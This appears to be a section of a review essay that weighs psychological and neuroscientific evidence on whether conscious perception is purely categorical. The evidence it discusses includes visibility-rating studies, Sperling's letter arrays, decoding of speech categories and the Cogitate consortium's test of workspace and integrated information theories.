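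Mandelbaum seems right that the basic-level advantage isn't just a matter of definition. Potter and Hagmann, for example, chose their basic names before they measured anyone's performance, and the result could have gone the other way. But the marks he lists also suggest another explanation. People retrieve words more easily if they learned them early and use them often, so they could be faster at the basic level even if vision delivered only shapes and thought supplied the concepts.

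Speed also seems to be a poor guide to which categories are visual. A conference abstract, *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization*, describes an experiment in which 16 people watched dashboard videos while researchers recorded their brain activity. Hazards have no typical shape, and whether something is a hazard depends on the situation. A moose, for example, is a hazard only if it is near the road. If people can categorise hazards as quickly as basic-level objects, then either vision supplies the concept of a hazard or fast categories needn't come from vision. Watching the road beforehand helped the viewers anticipate danger, but people usually have such help outside the laboratory too.

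### What speed can show

Mandelbaum and Block disagree about whether vision delivers *concepts*, but the thesis that conscious perception is always categorical doesn't depend on the answer, because Block accepts that people perceive categories and denies only that this requires concepts. On either view, categories are available early. The experiments support this well for clear pictures of familiar objects, but less well for objects that are blurred, upside down or easily confused with others.

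People may not consciously see a category as soon as the brain has computed it. Mandelbaum himself warns against confusing visual processing with visual experience when he defends the idea that vision might use "or" and "not", even though nobody ever sees a thing *as* red-or-green. The same warning applies to his evidence about speed. A signal at 120 milliseconds shows that the brain has begun to distinguish animals from vehicles, but the viewer's experience may take longer to form.

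The experiments also give no reason to think that experience lacks finer values. Nearly all of them tested only categorisation, so they could hardly have revealed such values. No participant had to set a slider to the exact tilt of the dog's head or match the yellow of the banana. People take longer to identify something specifically than to categorise it at the basic level, but "pigeon" and "German shepherd" are also categories, so the delay shows only that narrower categories take longer.

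When Potter and Hagmann's participants correctly said that they had seen a target with a basic-level name, they had to describe it further. Across the four speeds, they described it correctly on 43 per cent of the trials with a target. Even in such brief glimpses, they must have taken in something beyond the category the name had given them, though they had to put it into words.

An experiment with letters suggests that people can compare shapes before the letters' categories have much effect on the comparison. Lupyan, Thompson-Schill and Swingley (2010) asked people whether two letters looked exactly the same. B differs from b by as many pixels as from p, but B and b are the same letter. When one letter appeared 150 to 600 milliseconds before the other, people took 38 milliseconds longer to call B and b different than to call B and p different. When both letters appeared at once, the delay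 was only 11 milliseconds and might have been due to chance.

Lupyan and colleagues think the category gradually feeds back into vision and makes B and b look more alike. After five minutes of sorting letters into b's and p's, a new group showed a small but reliable delay even when both letters appeared together. This supports the warning by Ahissar and colleagues about training in digital answers. But the participants still saw that B and b had different shapes, answering correctly more than nine times out of ten.

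A single percept can also include both a category and finer detail. Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, propose that people perceive colours and shapes through mental qualities alone, but perceive a dog as a dog through both mental qualities and a concept. On this account, a person could recognise the beagle as a dog and see the particular brown of its ears in the same first glance.

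## What people report about brief and faint stimuli

Most of the recognition experiments asked people only for a category. Other researchers flash a word, digit or shape so briefly that people only sometimes notice it, then ask how clearly they saw it or let them give several answers.

These experiments bear on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether awareness comes in degrees, and whether its content is categorical. A driver on a dark road may be only faintly aware of an animal and still see it simply as a deer. Someone looking at a lemon in good light may be fully aware of an exact shade of yellow. The thesis of Ahissar and colleagues is about content, so finding out whether awareness is graded or all-or-none would not settle whether the thesis is true.

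*Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods can't distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. A participant who reports a "brief glimpse" of a picture may have been faintly conscious of it, or fully conscious of something blurry.

Clarity ratings can still help test the theory behind the thesis. If a percept becomes reportable when a network settles into one of a few stable states, visibility should jump as a stimulus gets stronger. A gradual rise would fit this account less well but wouldn't refute it, because a settled network's activity can still vary somewhat with its input.

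### Ratings that jump and ratings that climb

When two targets appear in a rapid stream of items, people often miss the later one if it comes within about half a second of the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate how visible a word was when it appeared during the blink. The scale had 21 positions, with labels only at the ends, but participants used it as if it had only two positions. They either identified a word as well as they did outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

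This result has not held up consistently. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* notes that a follow-up study found middle ratings for words during the blink, and that Sergent and Dehaene themselves found them when they hid words with masks. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* describes a single-continuum model that accounted for the answers of 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink.

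Experimenters' questions may create some of the jumps. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026), people reproduced how a stimulus had looked. When some trials instead asked whether a stimulus had been there, participants seemed to decide this on every trial before reproducing anything. When no trials asked the detection question, the threshold disappeared. People who decide "seen" or "not seen" before rating clarity might similarly favour the ends of the scale, even if their experience varied by degrees.

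Morten Overgaard and his co-workers found a more gradual pattern with simple shapes. They had participants make up their own clarity scale, and everyone ended up with four levels. Researchers now use these levels as the Perceptual Awareness Scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. *The graded and dichotomous nature of visual awareness* (Windey, Vermeiren and colleagues, 2014) describes a later experiment with textures, in which each extra 10 milliseconds of exposure made people four times more likely to choose one of the top two ratings. Accuracy also differed from one rating to the next, so people weren't choosing the middle ratings at random.

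As with slider ratings of speech, average ratings can change smoothly even when individual answers are all-or-none, so researchers also have to check how often people use the middle ratings. That check is limited because the scale has only four choices.

### The levels-of-processing hypothesis

The studies with abrupt ratings had mostly used digits, letters and words, and those with gradual ratings had mostly used colours, tilts and simple shapes. In *Subjective visibility depends on level of processing*, Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans (2013) proposed that this difference explains the conflict. According to their levels-of-processing hypothesis, awareness emerges gradually when a task requires people to process only simple features, and more abruptly when it requires them to process meaning.

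Twenty people were shown the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, in two shades of red and two of blue, for 10 to 80 milliseconds. A mask of small coloured squares came before and after each digit. In one task, participants said whether the digit was red or blue, and in the other, whether it was smaller or larger than 5. They then rated its clarity on the four-point scale. The digits were the same in both tasks, so only the judgement could make the ratings differ between them.

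To measure how abruptly clarity rose, the researchers fitted each person's ratings with an S-shaped curve:

rating = 1 + 3 / (1 + e^((c − x)/d))

Here x is the exposure time, c is the exposure at which the curve is halfway up, and d measures how gradual the rise is. If d is close to zero, the curve is almost a step. The average d was 1.80 for colour and 1.45 for number.

These values make sense if x counts steps of 10 milliseconds. A typical curve then rises from a quarter to three-quarters of its height over about 39 milliseconds of extra exposure in the colour task, and about 32 in the number task. The number curve was therefore steeper, but still far from a step. The evidence for the difference is also fragile, because the reported p-value of 0.046 fits a one-sided test. That test is defensible, since the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

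Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, give two reasons to expect this difference between colours and words. First, a person sees red whether they see 5 per cent or 95 per cent of a red patch, whereas a few pixels of the word "BOW" might reveal only a letter. Second, yellow blends gradually into orange, while letters don't blend into one another.

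Only the argument about pixels concerns how much of a stimulus people are aware of. The argument about yellow and orange concerns the content of their awareness, and if it is right, it counts directly against the view that conscious colour is always categorical. But the experiment didn't test this argument, because participants answered only "red" or "blue", and their clarity ratings could have risen slowly even if every digit had looked simply red or simply blue.

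Later tests have given mixed results. In *Does level of processing affect the transition from unconscious to conscious perception?* (2015), Anzulewicz, Asanowicz and colleagues had participants compare pairs of letters. Windey and Cleeremans report that these participants used the middle ratings more often in the low-level task. A comparison of colour judgements with word judgements did not show this pattern, but *The Level of Processing Modulates Visual Awareness* reports more middle ratings when people identified colours than when they told animals from objects.

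In *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing*, Watanabe and Moriguchi (2024) repeated the colour and number tasks online with adults and children aged 5 to 12. In the 85 people whose data they kept, the task made no difference to how gradually clarity ratings rose. Accuracy rose more gradually in the number task, the opposite of the prediction. Watanabe and Moriguchi write in their abstract that the results support the hypothesis, but in their discussion they say the results did not.

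Their experiment wasn't well suited to measuring steepness. To make the tasks possible for young children, they used exposures from 17 to 267 milliseconds in steps of 50. Accuracy rose mostly between the two shortest exposures, so they had little data on the rise itself. The adults alone showed a difference in the predicted direction on average, but their results didn't differ reliably from the children's.

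Attention also affects how gradually clarity rises. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, had people find a letter in a ring of letters and then say whether the faint scene behind it was indoors or outdoors. The search was easy when the other letters were all O's and harder when they varied. Clarity ratings rose more gradually with contrast when the search was hard. A typical curve rose from a quarter to three-quarters of its height over about 6.4 percentage points of contrast in the hard condition and 4.0 in the easy one. Participants judged the meaning of the scene in both conditions, so the level of processing can't explain the difference.

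People can therefore be more or less aware of a category such as "indoors". This fits the added-category claim, but it doesn't show that the category was part of what they saw from the start, because the experimenters had asked them for the category.

### Unclear wholes and clear fragments

Sid Kouider and his co-workers proposed in 2010 that awareness only appears to come in degrees. According to their partial awareness hypothesis, people can become aware of a word's features, letters and meaning separately, and each of these is either conscious or not. Someone shown a four-letter word could be aware of anywhere from zero to four letters, so their awareness of the word could appear to have five degrees.

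Defenders of the claim that we consciously perceive only categories should find it attractive to say that a person who sees a faint word perceives a small set of definite categories. A report of "almost clear" would then mean that the person perceived most of the word's categories.

However, faint experiences don't always seem to consist of fragments. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception* reports an experiment in which even weak experiences were enough to produce illusory figures, shapes that people see although only parts of them are drawn. The researchers concluded that a weak experience is unclear as a whole rather than made of separate pieces. If so, a person can see the same kind of shape more or less clearly, and is then aware of a difference that the shape's name doesn't convey. This counts against the category-only claim, but a difference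 in clarity doesn't show that she sees the shape's exact size or proportions.

Reports of fragments might also count against the added-category claim. Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans cite a 2007 experiment in which Li Fei-Fei and colleagues showed participants photographs of natural scenes and asked for free descriptions. After the shortest exposures, participants mostly mentioned shapes, contours and contrast. They mainly mentioned people, animals or whether the scene was indoors only after longer exposures.

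This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first percept of a scene is always its general kind. Windey and colleagues suggest that people become aware of the highest level of processing the brain has reached, which after a very short exposure may be no higher than a contour. Someone who reports a dark shape with a curved edge has consciously seen something without seeing what kind of object it was. She may still have categorized the edge, for example as "curved", so the result rules out only the version of the added-category claim on which every percept includes a kind of object or scene.

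### Six bets on one shape

A person who gives one answer per trial can't show whether she had other possibilities in mind. Jabar and Fougnie (2022), in *Perception is rich and probabilistic*, had 40 participants place six bets per trial instead. They used 360 shapes arranged in a circle, each slightly different from its neighbours. On each trial, one shape appeared for 40 milliseconds with 90 per cent of its black pixels removed, and participants then placed their bets around the circle.

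Each bet added a small bell-shaped hump, and participants earned points according to the humps' total height at the correct shape. The first bet counted double. Repeated bets in one place brought diminishing returns, which encouraged participants to spread their bets when they were unsure.

Participants spread their bets more widely on trials where their first bet was further off. This correlation was reliable in 33 of the 40 people, so they had some sense of how uncertain they were. The average error rose from 14.9 degrees for the first bet to 20.3 for the sixth, but the average position of all six bets was off by only 14.1 degrees. Jabar and Fougnie infer that the later bets contained information that the first one lacked.

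The researchers argue that if a person had one shape in mind and a feeling of confidence, she would scatter her later bets evenly around the first, which wouldn't bring the average closer to the truth. They also compared the pattern of each person's bets with that of the person's first-bet errors across trials. The two patterns were statistically indistinguishable for 32 people, but for only 11 when the researchers mirrored one of the patterns. So the lopsidedness of the bets also seems to have been informative.

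The improvement in the average is small, however, and one remembered shape could produce it. Suppose a participant remembers a single shape that is typically 14 degrees from the truth, and each attempt to find it on the wheel adds an independent error of 5 degrees. Her first bet will typically be off by 14.9 degrees and the average of six bets by 14.1. Real participants scattered their later bets more widely than this simple example assumes, but it shows that a better average doesn't require several shapes in mind. In a control experiment, Jabar and Fougnie let participants undo bets, and the average still improved. Undoing bets can correct obvious slips of the mouse, but not small errors in matching the remembered shape.

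People may also base their decisions on only a summary of the sensory information. Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev concluded in 2020, from four experiments with more than two possible answers, that most of the sensory information is lost before the decision. Jabar and Fougnie reply that people may have information but fail to use it well, so they asked for it directly. But bets for points may also reflect strategy. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) found that changing the payoffs didn't change how people reproduced what they had seen, so a shift in confidence needn't reflect a shift in experience.

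Even if the information is probabilistic, people may not be conscious of all of it at once. Jabar and Fougnie accept that each bet could be a separate sample and that a person may be aware of only one sample at a time. In the sampling model of speech, listeners build up graded ratings in much the same way.

The size of the errors is also compatible with coarse categories. If a participant sorted every shape correctly into one of six equal classes and always bet on the middle of that class, her average error would be 15 degrees, almost exactly what Jabar and Fougnie found. To test for coarse categories, researchers would have to check whether first bets cluster around a few shapes. However, people could convey how precise their impression was on a given trial. This counts against the category-only claim, though a defender could say that this was a judgement about the percept and not part of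 it.

### Letters that fade before people can name them

In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling published experiments in which people saw arrays of letters for 50 milliseconds. When shown three rows of four letters, they could name only about four letters, though they often said they had seen more. On other trials, a high, medium or low tone played just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to name. People named about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to name, about nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. The advantage shrank as Sperling delayed the tone, and disappeared at a delay of about a second.

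Ned Block thinks that people consciously experience all or nearly all of the letters in detail, but can name only a few before the rest fade. In his terms, phenomenal consciousness contains more than people can access. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* points out that Stanislas Dehaene and co-workers have challenged this view by citing change blindness, people's failure to notice large changes in a scene.

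On the rival view, people experience a few letters clearly and only fragments of the others, and fill in the rest from expectation. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider tested this in 2009 by putting distorted letters into the rows that people didn't have to report. Participants still felt they had seen only normal letters. If they had experienced every character in detail, they should often have noticed the distorted ones. Block could answer that they experienced the odd shapes but lost them before recognising them as odd, so the experiment weakens his reading without refuting it.

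Neither view directly settles whether experience is categorical, because each letter is a category. A more relevant result came when Sperling mixed letters with digits and told people to name only one kind. They did hardly any better than when they tried to name everything, which suggested that the brief visual store held shapes the brain had not yet sorted into letters and digits. Philip Merikle later found an advantage for this kind of cue, so the store may contain some categories.

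If Sperling was right about the store and Block is right that people experience its contents, then people consciously see letter shapes before categorising them as particular letters. That would count against the category-only claim. It would also make the added-category claim harder to defend, because its defender would have to rely on a broader category such as "writing". Ahissar and colleagues, who already classify this store as analog, could say that its contents belong to phenomenal consciousness, where people can't report them. What counts against this reply is that people could report any row the tone picked, so each row was access-conscious until it faded, even though people couldn't have reported all three.

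Ahissar and colleagues also cite *Experiencing without knowing?* (2023), in which Amir and colleagues looked more directly for experience without access. Block's example of such experience is a person deep in conversation who suddenly realises that a drill has been running outside for some time. Amir and colleagues created a situation in which people had no access to a stimulus while it was present but could later judge what it had been like. A second experiment suggested that unconscious processing and a reaction to the end of the stimulus couldn't fully explain these judgements.

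If people experienced the stimulus all along, Ahissar and colleagues can't equate "conscious" with "reportable". But a later judgement doesn't prove that people had the experience at the time. Claire Sergent and her co-workers have found that people see a faint striped patch better when their attention is directed to its location, even as much as 400 milliseconds after it vanishes. Perhaps a cue or a question sometimes makes a stimulus conscious for the first time. The same might be true of the letters in Sperling's cued row.

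### Recognising a word without knowing how it looked

In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) used late cues to test whether people can become aware of a word's meaning without becoming aware of its appearance. They flashed a French word for 12 to 48 milliseconds in a stream of masks. About a fifth of a second after the word disappeared, participants heard a spoken word that was either related to it (such as "porcupine" for "hedgehog") or unrelated. They then named the written word, said whether it had been in upper or lower case, and rated how visible it had been.

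A related cue made people better at naming the word, even after the researchers corrected for guesses based on the cue. It also made them better at detecting that a word had appeared, as measured by their visibility ratings. It didn't help them report the word's letter case or, in another experiment, whether the word had been above or below the centre of the screen.

Participants might have glimpsed a few letters and used the cue to work out the rest. To test this, the researchers ran experiments with 72 new people, in which the cue was the target word itself and came either before or after the masks. Cues in both positions improved detection, but only the early cue helped people report the word's letter case. If people had combined the cue with a few letters, the order shouldn't have mattered. The researchers conclude that the late cue gave people access to the word's meaning after the masks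 had disrupted its visual details.

They describe participants as "almost clueless" about those details, which overstates the result. In the first experiment, when people correctly named a word after a related cue, they got its case right 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent after an unrelated cue. Guessing would give 50 per cent. If the related cue helped people name some extra words whose case they could only guess, and they knew the case of the others as well as they did after an unrelated cue, the extra words would make up about 15 per cent of those correctly named. The same calculation for position gives about 26 per cent.

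On those trials, people may have been conscious of a word's identity and very little else. That fits the added-category claim well, and reverse hierarchy theory would predict it if scrutiny came too late to recover the details. It also shows what a purely categorical percept might be like, but the category-only claim requires every conscious percept to be purely categorical, and most weren't. Still, upper and lower case are also categories, as are "above" and "below". Participants who knew a word's case or position had more than one category for it, but the experimenters never asked for a continuous value such as its exact height on the screen.

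## Brain recordings of categories and continuous values

Brain recordings complicate a simple account that would support the categorical thesis. In this account, areas near the senses carry continuous values, later areas carry categories, and consciousness depends on the later areas. Ahissar and colleagues propose something similar. They place the first near-digital states in cortical networks and assume that the circuits for communicable ideas lie mainly, though not only, in the frontal lobes. But they also note that some electrical responses to speech follow the sound more closely than the phonemes. Other recordings, beginning with those from early areas, are harder to reconcile with the simple account.

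### Categories in the first auditory area

The primary auditory cortex is the first part of the cortex to process sound. In *Dynamics and maintenance of categorical responses in primary auditory cortex*, Chillale, Shamma and colleagues (2023) recorded from 816 neurons there in two ferrets. They had trained the ferrets to sort trains of clicks into slow (4, 8 or 12 clicks a second) and fast (16, 20 or 24). One ferret got water for licking after slow trains and the other for licking after fast ones. Each train lasted 1.1 seconds, and the ferrets had to wait another second before licking.

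A neuron that simply fires more as the clicks speed up will also fire more for the fast category. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted each neuron's activity with an equation of this kind:

firing rate = a + b × click rate + c × category

Here category is 0 for slow trains and 1 for fast ones. Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 4. Going from 16 to 20 clicks a second then adds two spikes a second, while going from 12 to 16 adds six, because that step also crosses the boundary. This imaginary neuron distinguishes sounds within a category, but much less well than sounds on opposite sides of the boundary.

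While the clicks were playing, the category term and the click rate each explained more of the ferrets' brain activity than expected by chance. The category term did so even when the ferrets were only listening, but not in a ferret that had never learned the task. During the one-second wait, activity reflected the category only when the ferrets were doing the task, and some of that activity may have come from expecting water or preparing to lick.

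So an early area can carry categories and graded values together. Ahissar and colleagues could explain this by feedback from higher areas, but Chillale and colleagues note that the category signal arose quickly enough to suggest that feedforward input produces it. The result also supports the warning by Ahissar and colleagues that training subjects to give digital answers can create categories. We know less about what the ferrets heard. They often licked by mistake for the unrewarded rate nearest the boundary, and nobody tested whether two trains sounded more different to them when the boundary lay between their rates.

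### Phonemes and finer detail in the same recordings

In 2010, Joseph Toscano and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people listened for particular words that varied in voice onset time, as "beach" and "peach" do. About a tenth of a second after a word began, the size of a response called the N1 changed steadily with voice onset time, with no effect of the phoneme boundary. A later response, the P3, reflected which word people were listening for. But it also varied with how good an example of the category the sound was, so the brain still retained acoustic detail after it had categorized the word.

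Other researchers have found categories in brain activity almost as early as the N1. Beach and colleagues cite recordings from the surface of the brain in which categorical information about consonants was strongest 110 to 150 milliseconds after the sound began. They asked whether the brain loses detail about the sound as categories emerge, and whether this depends on the task.

Researchers played ten syllables between /ba/ and /da/ to 24 adults and recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. Participants first watched for photographs on a screen and could ignore the sounds. They then labelled each syllable by choosing a picture of a ball or a dog. The researchers used decoding, training a statistical program to work out from brain activity what a person saw, heard or chose. The program identified better than chance whether the person had labelled a syllable "ba" or "da", starting at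 165 milliseconds and continuing on and off until 680.

This success is weak evidence for categories, because a program that had to separate "ba" from "da" would also do well if the brain's response grew in equal steps from the first syllable to the tenth. Similarly, listeners with only two buttons produce two categories whatever they hear. Beach and colleagues therefore also measured how well the program could distinguish the syllables in each of the 45 possible pairs, and compared the results with two models. In the perceptual model, two syllables have different brain patterns if people label them differently. In the ambiguity model, they have different patterns if one is clear and the other unclear, so the clearest /ba/ and the clearest /da/ count as alike.

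The perceptual model fitted better between 165 and 354 milliseconds, and the ambiguity model fitted better between 569 and 680, whether people were labelling the sounds or ignoring them. The program could also still decode the label in the later period. The category was prominent first and a finer distinction became prominent later, unlike in the simple picture, where the brain starts with detail and ends with a category.

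The ambiguity model treats the two ends of the series as the same, even though they differ most acoustically, so that finer distinction isn't a continuous record of the sound. The late activity may have more to do with how sure people were, as Beach and colleagues suggest for the labelling task. They also ask whether people are conscious of the ambiguity, since those who hear such a series in order usually report a sudden switch from "ba" to "da". In the earlier rating experiments, listeners could say that one /b/ was a poorer example than another, which suggests that they have some access to it.

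Beach and colleagues had expected labelling to make the brain patterns more categorical. They cite a brain-imaging experiment in which naming colours had this effect, compared with seeing the same colours while paying attention to something else. They found no such effect for syllables on either side of the boundary or within a category, but caution that their method may have missed one.

### Choosing any direction from 0° to 360°

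Many studies of perceptual decisions have found signs of people's choices in the parietal and frontal cortex. Participants in these studies usually had to pick one of a few options, such as left or right, so activity in these areas may have reflected categories that the experimenters supplied.

*Encoding of continuous perceptual choices in human early visual cortex* (Barbieri, Töpfer and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to report the direction of motion without giving them fixed options. In a brain scanner, 23 people watched moving dots for two seconds. All of the dots, about a fifth of them, or none moved together, and the motion could be in any direction. A bar then rotated like the hand of a clock, and participants pressed a button when it pointed in the direction they had seen. When all the dots moved together, the answers were close to the true direction. Participants were deliberately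 reporting on a continuous scale, although the researchers had excluded people who were imprecise in training.

The researchers could reconstruct both the true direction and the chosen one from activity in the early visual cortex, but they found little information about choices in the parietal cortex. If continuous choices depend on early areas, then a perceptual decision does not always need the late, categorical stage that the simple picture requires.

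But the reconstructions were very rough. Even in the most informative part of the visual cortex, with all the dots moving together, accuracy was only about 2.9 percentage points higher than with random motion. On the researchers' scale, this means an average error of about 85 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing. Data this noisy can't show whether the brain stored an exact direction or sorted directions into, say, eight classes. The continuous answers are better evidence of fine detail than the scans are.

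When the dots moved at random, participants could only guess the direction, so any sign of their choice had to come from the brain, not the screen. Barbieri and colleagues found no such sign in the early visual region they had chosen in advance, but found one in a narrower set of locations they selected later. The brain patterns for guessed directions also resembled those for real motion. Participants' eye movements predicted their guesses too, which might explain part of the result. The researchers argue that eye movements can't easily explain the resemblance, because they were unrelated to direction in the other conditions.

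### Information that the brain may not use

Decoding a category from the frontal cortex doesn't show that the person is conscious of the category, and the same is true of fine detail decoded from the visual cortex. An experimenter can sometimes decode information that no other part of the brain uses. Even if the brain does use the information, for instance to steer the eyes, the person may not experience it.

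Failing to decode something is also hard to interpret, because scanners and most electrodes add up the activity of many neurons. Suppose that half the neurons in a region fire ten times a second when a face looks left and two times a second when it looks right, and the other half do the opposite. One neuron from each half then add up to twelve firings a second for either face, so a measurement of the region's total activity can't distinguish the two faces, even though the region itself distinguishes them perfectly. Barbieri and colleagues also failed to decode direction from MT+, a region that many other studies have linked to seeing motion.

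Decoding also can't easily separate explicit categories from implicit ones. Researchers might be able to tell from activity in the visual cortex that a person is looking at a face simply because the activity reflects the face's particular shape, as a photograph does. The evidence for an explicit category is stronger when quite different examples produce similar activity, or when activity changes sharply at a category boundary, as it did in the ferrets.

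Categories and continuous values can also appear in the same pattern of activity. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (Smith, 2026) reviews work in which the similarity between brain patterns often matches the similarity between experiences, while members of a category form clusters. Patterns within a cluster can also be ordered. For example, the patterns for different greens might all be closer to one another than to the pattern for any blue, yet still run in sequence from yellowish to bluish.

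### Faces in the prefrontal cortex

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest test of whether consciousness depends on late areas. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared two theories with the help of their main supporters, who agreed on the predictions in advance. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobes) playing a central role. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and its supporters think the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain.

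The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people, using brain scans, magnetic recordings or electrodes inside the skull. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time and in plain view, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Each category had 20 different members, which faced left, right or forwards. Participants watched for two rare targets, such as a certain face and a certain object, so half the pictures belonged to categories that didn't matter for the task at that moment. The direction they faced never mattered for the task.

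The table shows how often a program decoded faces correctly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time for face or object, and 33 per cent of the time for the three directions.

| What the program decoded | Method | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Electrodes in the skull | Over 95% | About 70% |
| Face or object | Brain scans | About 75% | About 60% |
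| Direction of a face | Electrodes in the skull | About 95% | No better than chance |
| Direction of a face | Brain scans | About 45% | No better than chance |
| Direction of a face | Magnetic recordings | About 75% | About 35% |

The 35 per cent in the last row was just above chance, but the signal may have spread from the back of the brain. The electrodes also detected differences between individual objects, letters and letter-like shapes at the back of the brain, but none in the prefrontal cortex. Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back of the brain didn't help the program decode either category or direction.

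People who look at a face in plain view for a second can see which way it is turned, so the claim that they are conscious only of its category can't be right as it stands. These results seem to support that claim if consciousness depends on the prefrontal cortex, because the prefrontal cortex carries "face" but not which face or which way it is looking. But Ferrante and colleagues treat direction and identity as part of what their participants experienced. They ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything in consciousness, as workspace theory predicts, or only a subset such as abstract concepts and categories.

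A defender of the categorical view could reply that participants didn't need to notice the direction, so the prefrontal cortex might represent it only when someone asks about it. Individual neurons, which the study did not record, might also carry this information. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more easily. Ahissar and colleagues could also say that the direction of the face belongs to phenomenal consciousness, but they would then have to give up the category-only claim as a claim about experience.

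The experiment didn't test continuous values either. "Left", "right" and "forwards" are categories, and so is a particular person's face. The results suggest that the prefrontal cortex carries broad categories more strongly than narrow ones, but they can't show whether a face turned 28 degrees looks different from one turned 30.

The program could decode the category from the prefrontal cortex only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared, even when the picture stayed for a second and a half. It could decode the category from the back of the brain for roughly as long as the picture was there. People presumably still see a face as a face after 0.4 seconds, so if a conscious category requires a stable pattern of firing, that pattern is more likely to be at the back of the brain. However, Ahissar and colleagues allow that a network can store a stable state in the strength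 of its connections, which uses less energy than continued firing. Recordings of electrical activity could easily miss such a state.

Neither theory passed all its tests. Workspace theory had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond again when pictures disappeared, but it did not. The back of the brain lacked the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory requires. The consortium declined to name a winner, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. The decoding results were not a crucial test of integrated information theory, because that theory is about the information a network has for itself, not what an outside observer can read from it.

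### Seeing lines and seeing a face

In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same picture and changed what people saw in it, whereas the Cogitate researchers compared different pictures. Participants counted rectangles moving across a screen. An abstract face made of 32 bright lines appeared behind the rectangles for 0.3 seconds at a time. Some participants knew nothing about the lines, some knew to expect lines, and others knew that the lines made a face. The final analysis covered 32 people who had noticed nothing, 23 who had seen only lines and 30 who had seen a face.

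People who saw lines had a more negative electrical signal over the back of the head than people who had noticed nothing, from 190 to 315 milliseconds after the lines appeared. In people who saw a face, a similar signal began at about the same time but spread further and lasted longer. It differed from the lines group's signal over the right side of the head, from 233 to 350 milliseconds. The face group also had later positive signals that the lines group lacked. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how clearly they said they had seen the picture, so the extra activity probably doesn't just reflect a clearer view.

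The signal specific to the face came later than the signal the two groups shared. This order doesn't fit well with reverse hierarchy theory, which implies that people should become aware of a face before its lines. But a small difference between groups takes longer to become reliable than a large one, so the face signal may have started earlier than it seems. The researchers had also told the groups different things, and people may react more strongly to a face than to lines for social reasons.

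The lines group shows that people can consciously see something without recognising what it depicts, as they do with the picture puzzle of the bearded figure. But the group did have a category for what they saw, because the researchers had told them to expect lines. A better test of the added-category claim would use people who notice the picture without having been given any description of it. Hense and colleagues had nine uninformed participants whose reports didn't fit their group, presumably because they had noticed something, but left them out of the analysis. In a new experiment, researchers could ask such people to draw or match what they had seen, and only then ask them what it was.

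### Categorization without awareness

Victor Lamme wouldn't be surprised to find categories in early areas, because he thinks categorizing is the main thing neurons in the visual cortex do, whether or not the person is conscious. Some of these neurons respond to vertical lines, some to upward movement and some to faces, and most are just as selective under anaesthesia. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can still guess above chance whether something there is a square or a circle.

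People with healthy brains also categorise things they don't consciously see. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed digits and used a mask to stop participants from seeing them. An unseen 7 still affected how quickly people judged whether the next number was above or below 5. In another experiment, researchers made faces and houses invisible by showing oppositely coloured versions to the two eyes. Brain regions that specialise in faces or houses still responded to the images in their category.

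This is why Lamme ties conscious seeing to perceptual organization rather than categorization. But some of his evidence depends on a loose sense of "category". A neuron that prefers vertical lines has no sharp boundary, so its response isn't categorical by the standard definition. The problem with guesses between a square and a circle is that the experimenter supplied both options. The evidence from unseen digits is more convincing, because "above 5" has a definite boundary and the digits on each side of it don't share a shape.

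How much the brain processes an unseen stimulus seems to depend on why the person missed it. Noorman and co-workers (2024) compared people who were attending to something else with people who saw a degraded picture, matching the two groups' performance. Processing of more complex visual features remained relatively intact only when inattention caused the miss.

The thesis is that every conscious percept is categorical. It doesn't imply that every categorical process is conscious, so the existence of unconscious categories doesn't refute any reading of it.

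However, this reply makes brain recordings weaker evidence that conscious perception is categorical. If the brain categorizes things people don't see, then a category found in someone's brain while they are seeing something could belong to the processing that goes on without awareness, and not to what they see. Ahissar and colleagues also need to explain what has to be added to a category to make it conscious, since a network may settle on "above 5" while the person sees nothing.

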